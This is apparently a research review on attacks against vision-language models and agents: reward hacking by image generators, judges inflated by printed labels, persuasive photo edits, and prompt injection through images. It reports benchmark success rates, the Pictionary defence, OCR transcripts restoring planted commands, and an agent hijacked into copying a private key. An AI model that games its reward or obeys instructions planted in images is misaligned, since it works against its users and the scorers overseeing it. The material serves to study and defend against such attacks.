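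Every reward Hong and colleagues tried also let through structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one unflawed image and one that people had marked as flawed, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. Random guessing would pick the unflawed image 50% of the time.

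| Scorer | What it rates | Accuracy, with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 42% |
| HPS | Human preference | 53% |
| ORM | Match with the request | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of requested objects | 58% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | Visible flaws | 80% |

Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs because it checks whether a racket is present, and a warped racket still counts.

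ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 example pictures, without retraining the VLM. The score is the probability of the answer "no" relative to the alternative:

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

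Adding this score to the preference reward raised realism on a standard benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the beauty rating from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o produced both ratings, so the result partly shows that images tuned to score well with one VLM also scored well with another. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could exploit such errors.

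*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) draws on the similarity between reward hacking and adversarial perturbations. In both, a small change to a picture can produce a large, undeserved change in a model's output. The method therefore takes its feedback from a smoothed scorer, made by slightly varying both the picture and the scorer's weights. This reduces the reward for features that score well only under very exact conditions.

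### Unrequested writing in a recent generator

The problem persists with better generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.2-dev, one of the generators in the leakage test described earlier, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main scorer was trained on about 5 million votes in which people chose between two pictures. When they trained the generator on that score alone, the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse.

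They then added checks on whether the picture contained what was requested. This version beat the original generator in 64% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but an audit of 205 of its failures found two recurring faults. The new version added unrequested garbled text, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photographs when the request specified another style.

The direction of this drift seems to depend on the scorer and the starting model. Black and colleagues' pictures turned into cartoons, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a generator that drifted towards animation late in training and added people to scenes that did not call for them.

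Ban and colleagues' remedy for garbled text is a veto. A VLM checks each picture for garbled, misspelled or meaninglessly repeated text. If $z$ is the picture's preference score relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 when a check fails and 0 otherwise, the training uses

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

A picture that fails the check therefore loses any credit for being attractive, while passing adds nothing to the score, so the check doesn't become another score to optimise. When Ban and colleagues awarded points for passing instead, the win rate was 53%, compared with 63% for the veto.

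The veto did not improve the overall win rate, but clean text was more often the reason the model trained with it won. The best version averaged the weights of the models trained with and without the veto. The researchers saw no clear reward hacking on a different generator, Ideogram-4, and did not use the veto there.

This check tests for bad lettering, so a planted command would pass if it were neatly printed. A separate check penalises prominent unrequested details, but only for requests that call for strict adherence, which were about a third of the training set.

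### Labels that raise a judge's score

Adding text to a finished picture can also raise a VLM's rating of it. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked eight VLMs to rate how well 500 generated pictures matched their requests. They then altered the pictures in ways that did not improve the match. Printing the original request on the picture raised ratings most consistently. For indoor scenes, it raised GPT-4o's average rating by 44% and GPT-4.1's by 6%. For pictures of animals, it more than doubled the rating from the older LLaVA-1.5.

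The printed request, such as "generate a red dog", is phrased as an instruction. The judge treated it as evidence that the picture showed a red dog rather than a command to follow, much as LLaVA had done with the turtles.

Changes without words could also raise ratings. Drawing boxes around objects increased GPT-4o's rating of indoor scenes by 80%, and brighter pictures usually gained a few per cent. Filters that beautify faces raised some models' ratings and lowered others'.

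Warning the judge model made little difference. GPT-4.1-mini rated pictures with the printed request 5.8% higher under the standard prompt and 5.3% higher when told to disregard superficial changes. When it was asked to reason step by step, the increase was 6.0%. All of these models now have successors, but a VLM that checks drafts of an infographic does a very similar task. If the generator keeps revising until the VLM accepts a draft, that draft may be one whose faults the VLM missed.

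### Editing a photograph until models choose it

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied choices instead of ratings. It used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and hiring a candidate. An image editor made each picture more appealing while keeping the main subject recognisable. A VLM then compared versions and explained what would have changed its choice, and the editor used its comments for the next revision.

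The researchers treat the choices as evidence of a hidden value $U$ that the model attaches to each picture. The probability that it chooses picture $a$ over picture $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(a) - U(b))}}.$$

An edit that makes the model choose a picture more often has raised $U$. Researchers can therefore map the model's preferences from its choices, without relying on its descriptions of them.

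Nine VLMs and a group of people then compared the original, the picture after one edit and the final version in pairs, choosing one from each pair. The table shows the percentage of its pairings that each version won under the most successful of three editing methods. Each row adds up to about 150% because there are three pairings, each with one winner, and each version appears in two of them.

| Who chose | Original | One edit | Final version |
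|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22% | 57% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| People | 29% | 59% | 66% |

A single edit accounts for most of the shift. Gemini 3 Flash alone guided the revisions, but every model tested favoured the revised images. People favoured them by a similar margin, which suggests that the edits mostly exploit preferences that models share with people, rather than a peculiarity of machine vision.

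The changes that mattered were fairly ordinary. Hotels gained plants, warm light, expensive furniture and well-dressed guests. Houses were shown at twilight with better gardens and no power lines. Job candidates were given suits, smiles and office backgrounds, and products were moved from blank backgrounds into furnished rooms. One of the editing methods also added promotional text and logos to products. When the researchers asked an editor to apply the hotel and house themes directly, choices came close to those for the final versions, so the themes seem to cause much of the effect.

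Some of these edits went beyond presentation and added patios, pools and outdoor kitchens to houses. A buyer has good reason to prefer a house with a pool, but if the real house has none, the picture misrepresents it. Cherep and colleagues tested whether the subjects stayed recognisable by asking people to match originals with final versions. Both raters failed on only 11 of 400 pairs, 10 of them pictures of people. But a recognisable house can still have an invented pool, so the shifts combine a response to style with a reasonable response to false information.

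Cherep and colleagues' comparisons also gave the models little besides pictures to go on. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on copies of real shopping, travel and news pages, where each item also had a title and other text. When only one item's styling was changed, a strongly coloured background raised the share of trials in which agents clicked on it by about 12 percentage points on average, and a larger panel also increased clicks. Blurring the item's photograph had little effect, but blurring the whole panel, including its text, sharply reduced clicks. An edited photograph would probably sway an agent less on a page like this than in Cherep and colleagues' comparisons.

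As a remedy, Cherep and colleagues tried image normalisation, in which an image model evens out irrelevant differences between two pictures before anyone chooses between them. Three passes worked better than one, but some preference for the edited pictures remained, and the VLMs' choices more often depended on which picture came first. Averaged across the four tasks, the share of people choosing the final version over the original fell from 74% to 55%. Normalisation works partly by giving the original some of the edited picture's attractive features, which is a serious drawback if the agent needs to know what a room really looks like.

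### Commanding, mislabelling and persuading

A written command, a false label and a flattering appearance can all lead an agent to do something its user would not have wanted. They do so by changing different things:

| What the image contains | What it changes | Example in the infographic |
|---|---|---|
| A written command | The task the agent carries out | A line asking AI readers to forward a message |
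| A false label | What the agent believes | A growth figure labelled as inflation |
| A flattering appearance | How favourably the agent judges something | One supplier's results in a large, bright panel |

Only a written command in the image is an instruction. An agent misled by a label or an appearance is still working on the employee's task. These categories can overlap. A pool added to a picture of a house makes the house look more attractive and also misstates a fact, and a slogan on a product photograph can do both as well.

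Defences against prompt injection generally look for text commands to the model or try to stop the model from obeying them. A filter that searches for commands is unlikely to flag "six turtles" or a sunset. Training an agent to obey only its user doesn't help either, because the user did ask it to choose the best hotel. Permission limits can block an unexpected email but not a booking the agent is allowed to make.

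Catching a false label requires other evidence about the same fact. Covering the words and asking for the count again would have exposed the false label in the turtle picture, and Li, Wang and colleagues hid the text before scoring for much the same reason in their leakage test. The office agent can't cover the infographic's labels because it needs them. It could instead compare the figures with the typed summary used to make the infographic, if a provenance label records where to find that summary. This would reveal mistakes by the image generator but not errors already in the summary.

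To guard against flattering images, the agent could compare typed facts such as price, size and location before it looks at any photographs, and treat the photographs as the seller's claims. Asking a person to approve the choice helps less here than it would for an unexpected email, because the same pictures swayed people about as much as they swayed the models.

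## Do models obey text in an image as readily as typed text?

Most VLMs are less likely to follow a planted instruction in an image than the same instruction in typed text. This modality gap is very wide for some models and almost absent for others, and it can vary with the instructed task for a single model.

The office agent could read a stranger's sentence as text tokens on the original web page or as visual tokens on the infographic. If it obeys text in images much less readily than typed text, the infographic would be much safer to read than the web page, though perhaps still not safe enough for an agent that can send mail.

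### When a typed instruction and an image disagree

*Render Before Reading* first measured the gap with no attacker involved. The researchers wrote 21 pairs of instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as requests for a sentence about a cat and one about a dog, for French and German, or for capitals and lower case. Given only one instruction, each of the six VLMs tested complied almost every time, whether the instruction was typed or in an image, so the models could read the images and act on them.

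The researchers then gave each model both instructions at once, one typed and one in an image. They varied which instruction went in the image and whether the image came first, and repeated every combination five times, for 420 queries per model. All six models followed the typed instruction more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimi therefore followed the image about once in 420 queries, so its exact ratio could easily have been different.

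Following one of these instructions meant ignoring the other. An injection seldom forces that choice, because an agent can answer the employee's question about the figures and also forward a message. The experiment shows that typed text takes priority when the two conflict, but not how often an agent would obey a planted instruction that doesn't conflict with typed text.

### Drawing untrusted text on purpose

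The researchers used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as typed text. The software turns everything else into an image of text before the model reads it. That includes documents the user supplies and everything the agent's tools return, because the software usually can't tell which of these a stranger wrote. The software doesn't filter or reword anything, so a planted instruction still reaches the model in full.

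Role tags have a similar purpose, but an attacker can imitate a tag or, as Ye and colleagues found, the style of a more privileged speaker. An attacker who puts words in an image, however, cannot make them look like typed input to the model.

The researchers tested ten VLMs on two benchmarks, with seven fixed attack templates. In DirectInject, the user asks for a summary of a document and three facts from it. The document contains a planted instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer, and the attack succeeds if the model calls that tool, even if it gets the details wrong. In AgentDojo, agents carry out longer tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, and an attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. The table shows attack success rates for six of the ten models.

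| Model | DirectInject, typed | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, typed | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |

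Pictionary didn't raise the attack success rate on any model. But Grok 4.3 still made the planted call in nearly two-thirds of the DirectInject cases, so a developer can't assume a result for one model holds for another. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't fall much, since typed attacks succeeded against them at most 5.4% of the time.

The researchers also tried speech in place of images. GPT-Audio Mini followed 27.3% of the attacks when the untrusted text was typed but only 1.3% when it was read aloud. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% typed and 15.8% spoken, so the protection doesn't seem specific to vision.

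### Results against attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their methods once they know about a defence, so the researchers ran two automated adaptive attacks, each tuned separately for typed text and for images. They also paid seven experienced testers to spend 144 hours attacking four of the models. The testers could see each reply and tool call before they tried again. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model in at least one form.

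The researchers then replayed the attacks from every method against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted a combination of task and attacker's goal as compromised if any of these attacks worked.

| Model | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
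| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Three of the models showed almost no gap between typed text and text in an image. Almost every attack worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in either form. Few attacks worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but almost all of those that worked as typed text also worked as images. For the typed figure on Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers told the model to act without asking for clarification because it tended to put off vague financial requests. With its default prompt, none of the reported attacks succeeded.

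### What Pictionary costs

On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Pictionary lowered task success by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Two models dropped more on a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%.

An agent usually edits code by quoting the passage it wants to replace, so the edit fails if the agent misreads a single character. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted passage didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Its overall success fell much less because it could often recover by trying again. Long numbers also cause errors. When asked to copy out pages from AgentDojo, Haiku got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of those that contained digits or belonged to an email or web address.

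Misread numbers could also make the defence look better than it is. An agent that tries to send money to the attacker but miscopies the account number has obeyed the instruction, yet AgentDojo records a failed attack. When the researchers counted such attempts as successes, the rates for images rose by at most 6.2 points, so copying errors explain little of the protection.

Pictionary also raised the cost of running the agents by about a quarter to a half. Optical context compression saves tokens by packing a lot of text into each image, but Pictionary often uses a whole image for a tool output that would have taken 60 tokens as text.

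The researchers exclude attacks that begin as images, as the infographic does. Its words are already pixels when the office agent opens it, so Pictionary has nothing to convert. The agent has whatever protection its own modality gap provides.

### Why typed text carries more weight

*Render Before Reading* attributes the gap to how developers train models. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions, mostly with typed examples, while images appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. If this explanation is right, instruction training should widen the gap, and training on instructions in images should narrow it.

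To check for widening, the researchers ran DirectInject on four open-weight base models and their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Typed, base | Typed, tuned | Image, base | Image, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

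Tuning raised the typed rate more than the image rate in every pair. The paper's main text describes the gap as largely absent in base models, which fits Qwen3.5-9B well but not the larger InternVL model, whose gap was already almost 48 points before tuning. An appendix gives the weaker conclusion that tuning amplifies the gap but may not be necessary for it. The tuned versions also differ from the base models in everything else the developers did after initial training.

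The test for narrowing is closer to a proper experiment. The researchers fine-tuned three models to carry out about 12,400 harmless instructions drawn as images, with no attacks among the examples. After this training, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The researchers had left the visual encoders unchanged, so the increase arose in the language model. But they did not train comparison models on the same instructions in typed form, so some of the increase could come from the models becoming more obedient in general.

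If the explanation is right, the gap is a by-product of current training and could shrink without anyone intending it. Developers of agents that operate a computer through screenshots have good reason to teach them to act on what they see. Training the agents separately on which instructions to obey might compensate, but *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) found that such training carries over only partly from typed examples to images.

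### The gap depends on the request

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested whether the protection is equally strong for different kinds of command. The researchers planted a command in each of 191 documents and paired each document with a question that could be answered from it. Six models received the documents as typed text and as page images, with a typed warning that the material was untrusted. Each command called for one of three operations: appending a marker to the answer, putting the marker and the answer together in a set format, or replacing the answer with a fixed phrase.

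The table shows success rates for appending and replacement:

| Model | Append, typed | Append, image | Replace, typed | Replace, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0.00% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 3.60% | 0.00% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 0.00% |

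Qwen and Gemini have opposite weaknesses. Qwen abandons its whole answer to follow a command in an image more than three-quarters of the time, but it rarely appends the marker, so a developer who tested only appending would wrongly conclude that images almost eliminate the problem. Gemini almost never abandons its answer, but it appends the marker in nearly half of cases. The sixth model, GLM-5.3-Flash, behaved much like DeepSeek on both operations.

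These commands are harmless and involve no tools, and all six models are small or low-cost versions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading agent would send an email. The comparison between typed text and images is more reliable, because the question, the facts and the wording of the command were the same in both.

Drawing the same text differently shifted Qwen's replacement rate by more than 25 percentage points. Settings that made pages hard to read offered some protection but made the answers worse. On questions about documents with no command in them, Qwen's score for overlap with the correct answer was 48.72 out of 100 with the default settings and 42.21 with the coarsest. *Render Before Reading* found that the text's visual surroundings can matter too, since one alternative design lowered attack success by 6 to 8 points on three models. An image generator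 sets the size, style and surroundings of the words on an infographic without regard to security, so the model's protection varies from one picture to the next.

### Several attempts

The position and wording of a command also affected the results. In separate tests that changed both, Qwen appended the requested text in more than half of the image trials, compared with 5% in the main table.

An attacker who doesn't know which version will work can try several. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds would be

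$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, making eight instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 5% to 34%, or from 50% to more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version may resist them all.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* compared the two using a fixed list of prepared commands, which the researchers ranked on one set of documents and tried on 60 others. Qwen appended the requested text 37 points less often for images than for typed text with a single attempt, but only 3 points less often with eight. For formatting, both forms reached 100%. Gemini's gap also largely closed for appending and formatting but remained for replacement. For GPT-5-nano, a clear gap remained for all three operations however many attempts the researchers allowed.

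A stranger can easily try the infographic a second time, because the reporting agent gathers pages every week and the same person can write on several of them.

### Reading a command without obeying it

A model that ignores a command in an image may have failed to read it. To test for this, the researchers gave three models additional tasks with the same documents. In one, the model had to copy the passage containing the command without acting on it. In another, it had to say which operation the command requested and name the exact marker or phrase.

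Gemini correctly copied 91% of the appending commands in images and identified 91%, but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied 52%, identified 64% and obeyed none. Poor reading therefore explains at most some of the failed attacks on GPT-5-nano.

When asked to copy out typed replacement commands, Qwen carried them out instead in 89 of 90 cases. When the same commands appeared in images, it copied 76% of them correctly. Anyone looking only at the copying score would think Qwen could barely read typed text, so the test needs to record obedience separately.

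The researchers also kept the pages the same and changed what the user had typed. One request prohibited the operation in the document and another permitted it, without describing the operation. With permission, Gemini obeyed every time, whether the command was typed or in an image, and Qwen became much more likely to follow commands in images to add to its answer or format it. GPT-5-nano also obeyed more often, but its rate for images stayed far below its rate for typed text. All three models had evidently read more commands than they followed. An employee who tells the office agent to follow every instruction in an infographic would remove much of this protection.

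### A transcript brings the command back

Some document systems give the model an OCR transcript instead of the page image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested the effect on Qwen, using the appending and formatting commands. Qwen obeyed 1.11% of the commands when given page images, 41.80% when given OCR transcripts of the same pages, and 70.96% when given the original typed documents.

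Recognition errors in the transcripts mostly affected how exactly Qwen reproduced the marker. Correcting the errors in the command improved exact reproduction by 14 points but raised obedience by only about 3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A planted instruction can therefore still work after being drawn in an image and transcribed with some errors.

Models often reason better about typed text, which gives developers a good reason to use transcripts. On the original questions, the six models scored 93% to 102% as high with page images as with typed documents. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen scored only 62% as high with images as with typed text, and GPT-5-nano scored 89% as high. The other four models lost little or nothing.

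Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a possible reason. They gave seven models the same problems as typed text and as images, and examined more than 5,000 errors. The models generally read the images well enough, but most skipped the working and gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter than for the typed versions. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of school mathematics problems when they were typed and 31% when they were in images. When it first transcribed each image and worked from the transcript, it solved 95%. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* did not test whether missing reasoning caused Qwen's worse results on questions about two passages.

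Together, the two results suggest that transcribing an image can restore the model's reasoning but can also turn a planted command into typed text, the form the model is most likely to obey. Sun and colleagues avoided the transcript by fine-tuning two open models on images of questions, paired with the worked answers the models had given when the same questions were typed. This raised accuracy on images to at least the typed level. They did not measure whether the training also made the models more likely to obey commands in images.

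### Where the model holds a command

Researchers can study how a command takes effect by changing a model's internal vectors while it runs. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, those vectors influence the behaviour.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, applied this to models that read only text. They worked in three steps:

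1. They averaged the model's internal state, at the last token before its reply, over cases in which it resisted an attack.
2. They ran an attack that the model normally obeyed and overwrote its state at one layer with this average.
3. They let the model finish its reply and recorded whether it now resisted.

In a version of Qwen3 with 36 layers, the change had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from complying about 90% of the time. Yet a simple classifier could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, so the model held information about the attack many layers before that information determined the reply. Most of these attacks came from the user. In one of the tests on commands in retrieved documents, which are closer to the infographic, the average state worked no better than random numbers of the same overall size.

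*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* patched the tokens of the command itself in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each document had two versions, one with a command and one with a neutral description in its place. The researchers added the difference between the two versions' internal vectors to the neutral run at one of two early layers. The model then sometimes carried out an operation that its document had not requested. This happened for all three operations in both typed text and images, though less often in images. Random changes of equal size had no such effect, and neither did the same change at other positions in the document.

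Wen and colleagues found that control came from late layers, while these effects came from early ones. The results are compatible because the two studies changed different token positions. Information about a command probably starts at the command's own tokens and, in later layers, reaches the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply.

Typed commands and commands in images differed more sharply when the researchers tried to change which code the command named. They put two random codes in each document, had the command name one of them, and then replaced the vectors at the command's position with vectors from a run whose command named the other code. Qwen switched to the other code about as often as it normally produced the correct one when the command was typed, but almost never when the command was in an image. A classifier could identify the named code from the visual tokens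 at the command's position with 98% accuracy, but the model was evidently also getting the code from somewhere else.

To find out where, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw information from others. The table shows how often Qwen carried out the command with the exact code.

| What other tokens could not draw on | Typed, append | Typed, format | Image, append | Image, format |
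|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| The command's own tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| The whole page with the command | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blocking the command's tokens stopped typed commands completely but hardly affected those in images, because the visual encoder had already spread the command's information to other tokens across the page. The researchers confirmed this by keeping the block in place and replacing the page's remaining visual tokens with those from a page without a command. Qwen then stopped obeying. When the replacement tokens came from a page that named the other code, Qwen responded as it did to that page.

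This part of the study used one model, 48 documents and two operations, so other visual encoders may spread commands less. Hiding a command from Qwen requires covering the words in the picture before the encoder processes it.

### How a weaker channel can still be dangerous

Earlier work presented images as an unusually effective way to attack models, which seems to conflict with the finding that models obey typed commands more often than commands in images. The two seem to conflict partly because the gap between two rates shows little about how high either rate is. Haiku 5.5 had a gap of only 2.5 points for appending because it almost never obeyed in either form. Qwen's gap for replacement was about 21 points, but it still obeyed 78% of the commands in images.

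The comparison also applies only if the attacker could have used typed text. The sentence on the infographic reaches the office agent only through the image, so any success rate above zero adds risk. A company that filters only typed input would also miss the sentence.

Many of the earlier studies also tested jailbreaks, not injections. *Render Before Reading* treats refusing and following instructions as separate behaviours that are both weaker for images. A model may therefore be less likely to follow a stranger's command in an image, but also less likely to refuse a user's harmful request in one. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the test. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, when Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) moved harmful requests into images on three open-weight models, attack success rose by an average of 7 points.

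Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that two commercial models complied with harmful prompts less often when the text was in an image than when it was typed. They gave four models 1,000 prompts in both forms. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed prompts and at most 8% of those in images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. Qwen3-VL-4B complied with almost half in either form. Nearly a quarter of the prompts contained strings of characters computed to influence a model that reads them as typed tokens, and these prompts lost most of their effectiveness against GPT-4o as images. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also became less effective on both commercial models, so the computed strings cannot account for the whole difference.

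Images can also mislead a model without giving it an order, and here the gap often disappears or reverses. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what each model had previously answered from memory. For each model, they calculated how often it adopted the passage's answer in all three of its replies. If that rate is $E_I$ for images and $E_T$ for typed text, their measure of the difference is

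$$G = 100 \times \frac{E_I - E_T}{E_I + E_T}.$$

A positive $G$ means that the model accepted a passage more often from an image than from typed text. On one of two sets of questions, $G$ was 43 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means that it accepted the passage 2.5 times as often from an image. $G$ was 15 for GPT-5.4, close to zero for most of the open-weight models, and negative for the older LLaVA models, which accepted typed text more often.

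When a typed passage and an image supported different false answers, a model's answer often depended on which source came first. On the same set of questions, 8 of the 13 models switched which source they favored overall when the order changed. Telling models to consider both sources reduced the imbalance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but increased it in GPT-5.4.

This matters for one of the checks proposed earlier, in which the office agent compares the infographic with the typed summary behind it. If the infographic labels a growth figure as inflation and the summary labels it correctly, the agent may still rely on the infographic, and its choice could depend on which it opened first. Using ordinary software to compare the figures and report any mismatch would avoid leaving that choice to the model.

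## How often do instructions in images change what an agent does?

Instructions in images have made most of the agents researchers tested take actions their users never asked for, but the measured rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers designed the tests.

The company with the infographic needs to know whether the office agent sends the email. Researchers can find this out only by giving the agent tools and checking what it does with them.

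### Why success rates cannot be compared directly

*Render Before Reading* found that attacks drawn as images compromised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 16.7% of its banking cases. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) got the same model to make a planted tool call in 47% of cases. The first study replayed a shared pool of attacks during banking tasks. The second used an automated search that could make up to 1,600 attempts on each case, and the user had only asked a question about a document. Both studies counted a case as a success if any attempt worked, so neither figure is the chance that one infographic will make an agent send an email.

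Three other studies differ from these and from one another. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate an Android phone, and *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of popular websites.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | What the attacker has |
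|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHijack* | 120 for each of 5 models | The computer ends up changed as the attacker intended | The model itself |
| *VPI-Bench* | 306 in total | Two of three judge models say the agent completed the planted task | Prepared instructions |
| *Repeat-After-Me* | 100 per model for each goal | An exact tool call, or disclosure of a specific private detail | Up to 1,600 queries per case |
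| *MobileInject* | 108 for each pairing of model and agent software | The phone ends up in the state the attacker intended | Prepared instructions |

When researchers check the final state of a computer or phone, they also measure the agent's competence:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{agent tries}) \times P(\text{agent succeeds} \mid \text{agent tries}).$$

A less capable agent can therefore score as well as a careful one. If developers later give it a more capable model that is just as easy to mislead, the second factor and the harm both rise.

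### How an attack thins out along the way

The agents in *AgentHijack* work from screenshots. At each step the model reads a screenshot and writes a reply, a program called a parser turns the reply into a click, keystroke or command, and the computer carries it out. Liu and colleagues placed an adversarial perturbation, with no legible instruction in it, in one region of a web page that the agent visited during an ordinary task. They combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four ordinary tasks, and ran each combination once on each of five models, which makes 600 cases. They measured success at three points:

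- Text: the model's reply contained the whole target command. This happened in 507 cases, or 84.5%.
- Action: the parser recognised the reply as the intended action. This happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%.
- Outcome: a check of the computer found the intended change, such as a copied private key, an altered settings file or a stopped service. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%.

Assuming that every case that passed a later check had also passed the earlier ones, 56% of the commands became actions and 43% of the actions had the intended effect. The losses varied a great deal between models:

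| Model | Text | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS produced the target command every time but never caused harm, because it tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting. Qwen3.5-4B alone accounts for 67 of the 122 harmful outcomes, so the overall rate of 20.3% describes most of these agents poorly.

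Part of the first drop may come from a change in test conditions. In places, Liu and colleagues describe the text measure as a test on stored screenshots, while the other two measures come from live web pages, where the browser can crop or compress the pattern. In a separate check, the pattern produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position on the page, but in none of 96 trials at eight nearby positions.

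Liu and colleagues' attack is poorly suited to the infographic. They had full access to each model, computed patterns for that model, and controlled where the patterns appeared on the screen. Someone who replaces a file in a shared folder rarely knows which model will open it or at what size. An image generator is also unlikely to reproduce a computed pattern.

The ordinary tasks also made the attack easier because they all required the agent to open a terminal (the window in which people type commands to a computer), which was the first step of every attack. An agent with no reason to open one might be harder to divert.

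Successful attacks could be hard for a user to spot. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then went back to installing the software as its user had requested.

### How the website and the task change the result

*VPI-Bench*, from June 2025, used legible instructions. Cao and colleagues built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and planted instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. About 72% of the cases were for computer-use agents, which can open local files and run programs as well as use websites. The rest were for browser-use agents, which work only on websites.

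Three language models classified each run from its log, according to whether the agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. Their majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. The table shows the planted task's completion rate for four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
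| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
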